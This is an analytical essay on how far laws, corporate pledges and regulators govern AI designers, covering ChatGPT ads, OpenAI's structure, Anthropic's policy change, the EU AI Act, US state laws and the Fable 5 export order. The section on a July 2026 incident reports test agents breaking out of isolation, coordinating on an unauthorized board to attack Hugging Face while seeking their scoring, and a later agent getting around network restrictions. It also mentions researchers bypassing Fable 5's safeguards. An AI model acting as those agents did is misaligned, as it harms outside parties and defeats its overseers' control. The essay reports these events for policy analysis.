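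Outside researchers could test the promise that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. They could ask it the same shopping questions from the same free account before and after a brand starts advertising, and count how often it recommends the brand. Comparing brands that start advertising with similar ones that don't would help to separate the effect of the ads from ordinary updates to the model. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a useful start, but its large-scale analysis examines who sees the ads rather than whether they affect the answers.

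### Companies that try to bind themselves

A company that expects to face temptation can try to limit its own choices in advance. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) quotes this promise in reporting on a Texas lawsuit that accuses the company of misleading users. In the framework's terms, the nonprofit form was an attempt to guarantee a benevolent designer without relying on a regulator.

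The promise became harder to keep as AI became more expensive. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 to attract investors. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had legal control but couldn't use it against the people who made the company valuable. In 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of it, according to Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

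Musk, who had donated \$38 million to the nonprofit, sued, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned its mission. His lawyer compared the result to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI replied that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took only two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals \$134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) cites the verdict form to show that the jury answered only questions about the time limit. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding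 and suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026).

The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke a promise to the public. The case also shows how hard it would be for most people to enforce such a promise. The plaintiff was a wealthy donor who also runs a competing AI company, and he still lost because he sued too late. An ordinary ChatGPT user who thought the company had abandoned its mission would have had a weaker claim and far less money to pursue it.

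Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A company loses least by pausing when it is far ahead, and the new policy leaves room for a pause mainly in that situation. A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer who stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. Gan's model, in which slowing down alone achieves far less than a common limit, supports this argument. But a company that just wanted to keep selling its products could make the same argument, and outsiders can't tell from the policy which reason mattered more.

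Many of the people a pause was meant to protect have never used an Anthropic product. They learned of the change because the company published it, and they had no vote on it. The episode is evidence that competition can weaken a promise even at a company that has made safety central to its identity. It supports the part of the coverage claim about rules needing to come from outside, but it doesn't show that any government will write them.

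### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 comes closer than any of these cases to showing what would happen if designers' intentions were good and stayed that way. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the outside world. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

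METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI wanted an accurate test and had nothing to gain from attacking Hugging Face, which wanted to be left alone. In the earlier formula for overall safety, the attack is a failure in $g$, the chance that a system is safe when its designer means well. Raising $b$, the share of benevolent designers, to 1 would not have prevented it. OpenAI contained the agents and paused part of its training for two weeks, but it had not solved the problem. In September, an agent in another training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

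The off-switch theorem has a known gap, which is that a robot might disable its switch if it could learn about a person's preferences in another way. The agents at OpenAI seem to have had a similar motive when they searched for information about their score where nobody had permitted them to look. The resemblance is loose, because they were not solving an assistance game and a test's scoring code is not a person's preferences. Still, seeking information about what earns reward doesn't necessarily make a machine safer, and researchers would have to deal with that even if regulators made every company benevolent.

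The incident doesn't completely separate technical alignment from the governance of designers, because OpenAI chose how securely to isolate the agents and how closely to monitor them. A company in a race has reasons to do less of both. It is unclear whether that happened here. To find out, an investigator would need the company's records of those decisions as well as the agents' messages.

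## Laws and enforcement: what regulators have required of designers

An outside investigator needs a legal right to OpenAI's records to find out how the company isolated and monitored the agents that attacked Hugging Face. European Union regulators have had such a right since August 2, 2026. The coverage claim depends partly on powers like this and partly on whether regulators can use them to ask whom a system serves.

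### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It requires all providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

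The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office first used these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as the 24th. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

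*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, technical progress is adding to regulators' work, contrary to the independence claim.

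Stuart Russell and others signed an open letter that month urging the EU to follow its requests for information with evaluations, removals from the market and fines. After almost four months, enforcement had apparently not gone beyond those requests. The signatories also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

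Little of this applies to the shopping company. If it builds its assistant on another company's model, it generally isn't the provider of a general-purpose model and has none of these duties. It must still tell shoppers that they are talking to an AI, under rules that also took effect in August. The act's stricter rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest.

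The act's ban on manipulation does apply to the company. Since February 2025 the act has prohibited AI systems that distort people's behavior through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. But the ban covers only systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and according to the preamble, lawful commercial practices such as advertising don't count as manipulation in themselves.

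In the earlier example, a shopper who settles for her second-best boots loses 2, and no authority is likely to call that significant harm. A customer in financial trouble would have a stronger case against an assistant that steered him to a payday lender, as most models did in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

The EU has been more willing to act against specific harms. In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images from Grok appeared on X, the Commission opened an investigation under another law, the Digital Services Act. Since December 2, the AI Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent.

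### State laws in the United States

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above \$500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and protect whistleblowers. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than \$1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to \$1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a larger developer's annual revenue.

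Each company writes its own framework and the law then requires the company to follow it, so a company that promises less is harder to accuse of a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and the dispute was largely about how to read the framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and can face penalties of up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones.

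California also has a law on AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Audits should help with the weakness the open letter identified in Europe, that regulators rely on what companies report about themselves. How much they help the shopper depends on what the auditor has to examine, because an auditor who checks a company's precautions against catastrophe has no reason to look at commissions.

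### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models. In September, a coalition of advocates had to ask the White House to publish the resulting framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

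The White House accord of September 29 is public but equally voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the accord as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company will monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and send the reports to an independent committee of its board.

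Trump called the accord "morally binding," but no court can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no government auditor and no common testing method.

For a shopper using an AI assistant, the accord's wording matters more than its legal status. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, in which companies commit to controls that ensure their technology "behaves as intended." An assistant built to earn commissions meets that standard when it earns them, so even a legally binding version would leave the company free to decide what the assistant is for.

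The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. A similar proposal in the House, a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, contains provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, but Congress has not enacted it.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

The strongest federal action came ten days after the executive order. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version of a new model it had released on June 9. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, released to selected partners, had fewer. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

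Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the order, but there is good evidence for it. Anthropic described it the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Reuters later saw a copy. In July the Commerce official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

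The reasons for the order are less clear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, according to the Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

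David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that, based on its own tests, the flaw was narrow and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't easily judge between the two accounts.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic had also offered the government earlier access to future models. OpenAI, which was under no such order, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

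The order took effect within hours, three days after the product's release, which shows that governments can stop a powerful AI company. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so by predictable rules. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether he had tested other companies' models against it, and who could decide to restore access.

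In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal authority plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. He thinks Congress should set standards and a process. Anthropic similarly said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent procedure "grounded in technical facts."

The executive order's statement about licensing restricted only the section it appeared in, so the Commerce Department didn't violate it. But a company that had read the statement as a promise would have been badly mistaken. The order protected national security and didn't concern how well Fable 5 served its customers, who lost the model regardless.

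### What the laws leave to the designer

The table sets four of the designer's choices against the main instruments.

| Designer's choice | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord | Order on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | The company decides; some users of high-risk systems must assess effects on people's rights from December 2027 | The company decides, but must plan for catastrophic risks to the public | The company decides | The company decides, subject to national security |
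| How people are weighted | No weights, but a ban on exploiting certain vulnerable groups | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Who holds the switch | The company; the Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model | The company | The company | The Commerce Department, for 18 days |
| Who may retrain | The company; the Commission can demand corrections | The company, which must report on substantially modified models | The company | The company, which added a filter to get the order lifted |

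These instruments mostly govern catastrophic risk, documentation and specific harms. The switches in the third row stop a model for everybody, and none lets a shopper stop a purchase. The act's rules for high-risk systems will require that a human can interrupt them, but that human works for the organization using the system. For example, a bank's employee could halt a lending system, but a loan applicant could not.

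The assessment in the first row comes closest to addressing whose interests should count. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private firms, such as lenders, will have to describe which groups each system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. According to Uuk, the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until January 2027. Korinek and Balwit propose a similar assessment for any system with broad social effects. The EU version doesn't cover ordinary shopping assistants, and an organization that completes it honestly may still put its own interests first.

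### Consumer protection and the duty of loyalty

Older laws fill some of these gaps. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any company whose practices are deceptive or unfair. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition.

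The FTC has applied the first test to a biased ranking. LendEDU, a loan comparison website, called its ratings objective, but the FTC said lenders could pay for higher positions. LendEDU agreed to pay \$350,000 in 2020. The shopping company would run the same risk if it advertised its assistant as impartial. Under the same test, it could be deceptive for OpenAI to break its promise that advertising won't influence ChatGPT's answers.

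A company that makes no promises about its assistant faces less legal risk. The assistant could show the shopper only boots that earn the company a commission and describe them truthfully. The FTC could argue that hiding the commission was deceptive, but it would have to show that shoppers believe such an assistant is a neutral adviser.

Consumer law protects the shopper's veto better. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay \$2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Much of the case concerned screen layouts and button labels, which are the tools a company would use to get careless approvals. In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, though an open investigation doesn't establish that any of them broke the law.

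EU consumer law requires more disclosure. A company must disclose when a seller has paid for a higher place in search results. If it lets people search across several sellers, it must also state the main factors behind the ranking and their relative importance, which is close to making it publish the weight $w$ on its commission. These rules plausibly cover chatbots, since the legal definition of a ranking doesn't depend on the technology. But the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that disclosure may not change what people buy.

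Competition law can forbid a biased ranking altogether. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service above its rivals' in search results. This is good evidence for the "can" in the coverage claim, because the Commission detected a ranking that favored its designer, proved it and won in court. But the case rested on harm to competition by a dominant company, so the same argument wouldn't work against a small shopping company. The case was also slow, as the Commission opened its investigation in 2010 and Google didn't lose its final appeal until 2024.

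The nearest legal equivalent of a common payoff is the fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires trustees, lawyers and many financial advisers to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. An adviser who steers a client to a worse product to earn a commission breaches this duty unless the client knew about the conflict and agreed to it. Under this duty, the shopping assistant couldn't hide the better boots. But the duty generally applies to people in recognized roles or those who have agreed to act on another's behalf, and the company can state in its terms of service that it is only a seller.

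In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a duty of this kind for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive technology to deal with investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. The proposal shows that regulators can draft a rule about whom a system serves, at least in a field that already has duties of loyalty. Critics said its definition of the technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet, and the agency withdrew it in June 2025.

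The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed extending fiduciary duties to online companies that collect personal data. Legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that the directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders, and that the two duties conflict when the business model works against users. Lawmakers could settle that conflict by stating which duty comes first. They would still need other rules to protect third parties, such as a small bootmaker, because an assistant's duty of loyalty would be only to the shopper.

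### Young laws and fast-moving companies

A defender of the division of labor can fairly reply that most of the AI laws are too new to be evidence against it. The EU's powers over general-purpose models are four months old, New York's law is not yet in force, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. American drug regulation also began narrowly, with a 1906 law that punished false labels. Companies did not have to show that a new drug was safe until 1938, or that it worked until 1962. By that standard, duties to document and disclose are a normal beginning, and duties about whom a system serves may follow.

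The same history supports the critics. The law took 56 years to require evidence that medicines worked, and a drug disaster prompted each of the later steps. AI companies also change their products much faster than drug companies do.

Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that draft EU rules from October 2026 would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. A company that replaced its model every three months would release 20 versions in the first five years. The prospect of a late fine can still deter the company, but a fine in 2031 would not help someone the 2026 version misled. The Fable 5 order was fast enough, but it was issued without a published standard or review by other agencies.

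Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that called for firm use of regulators' new powers under the EU's AI Act, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years," according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). That period ends in February 2027.

Foreign pressure may also weaken enforcement. Soares recounts that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. That pressure could also ease. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, and Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU officials now hope for more American cooperation on global rules.

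The age of the laws matters less for the gaps in the table, because experience can make regulators better at enforcing existing duties but doesn't add new ones. New York's law, which takes effect in January, will bind the developers of the most powerful models but won't change what the shopping company owes its customers.
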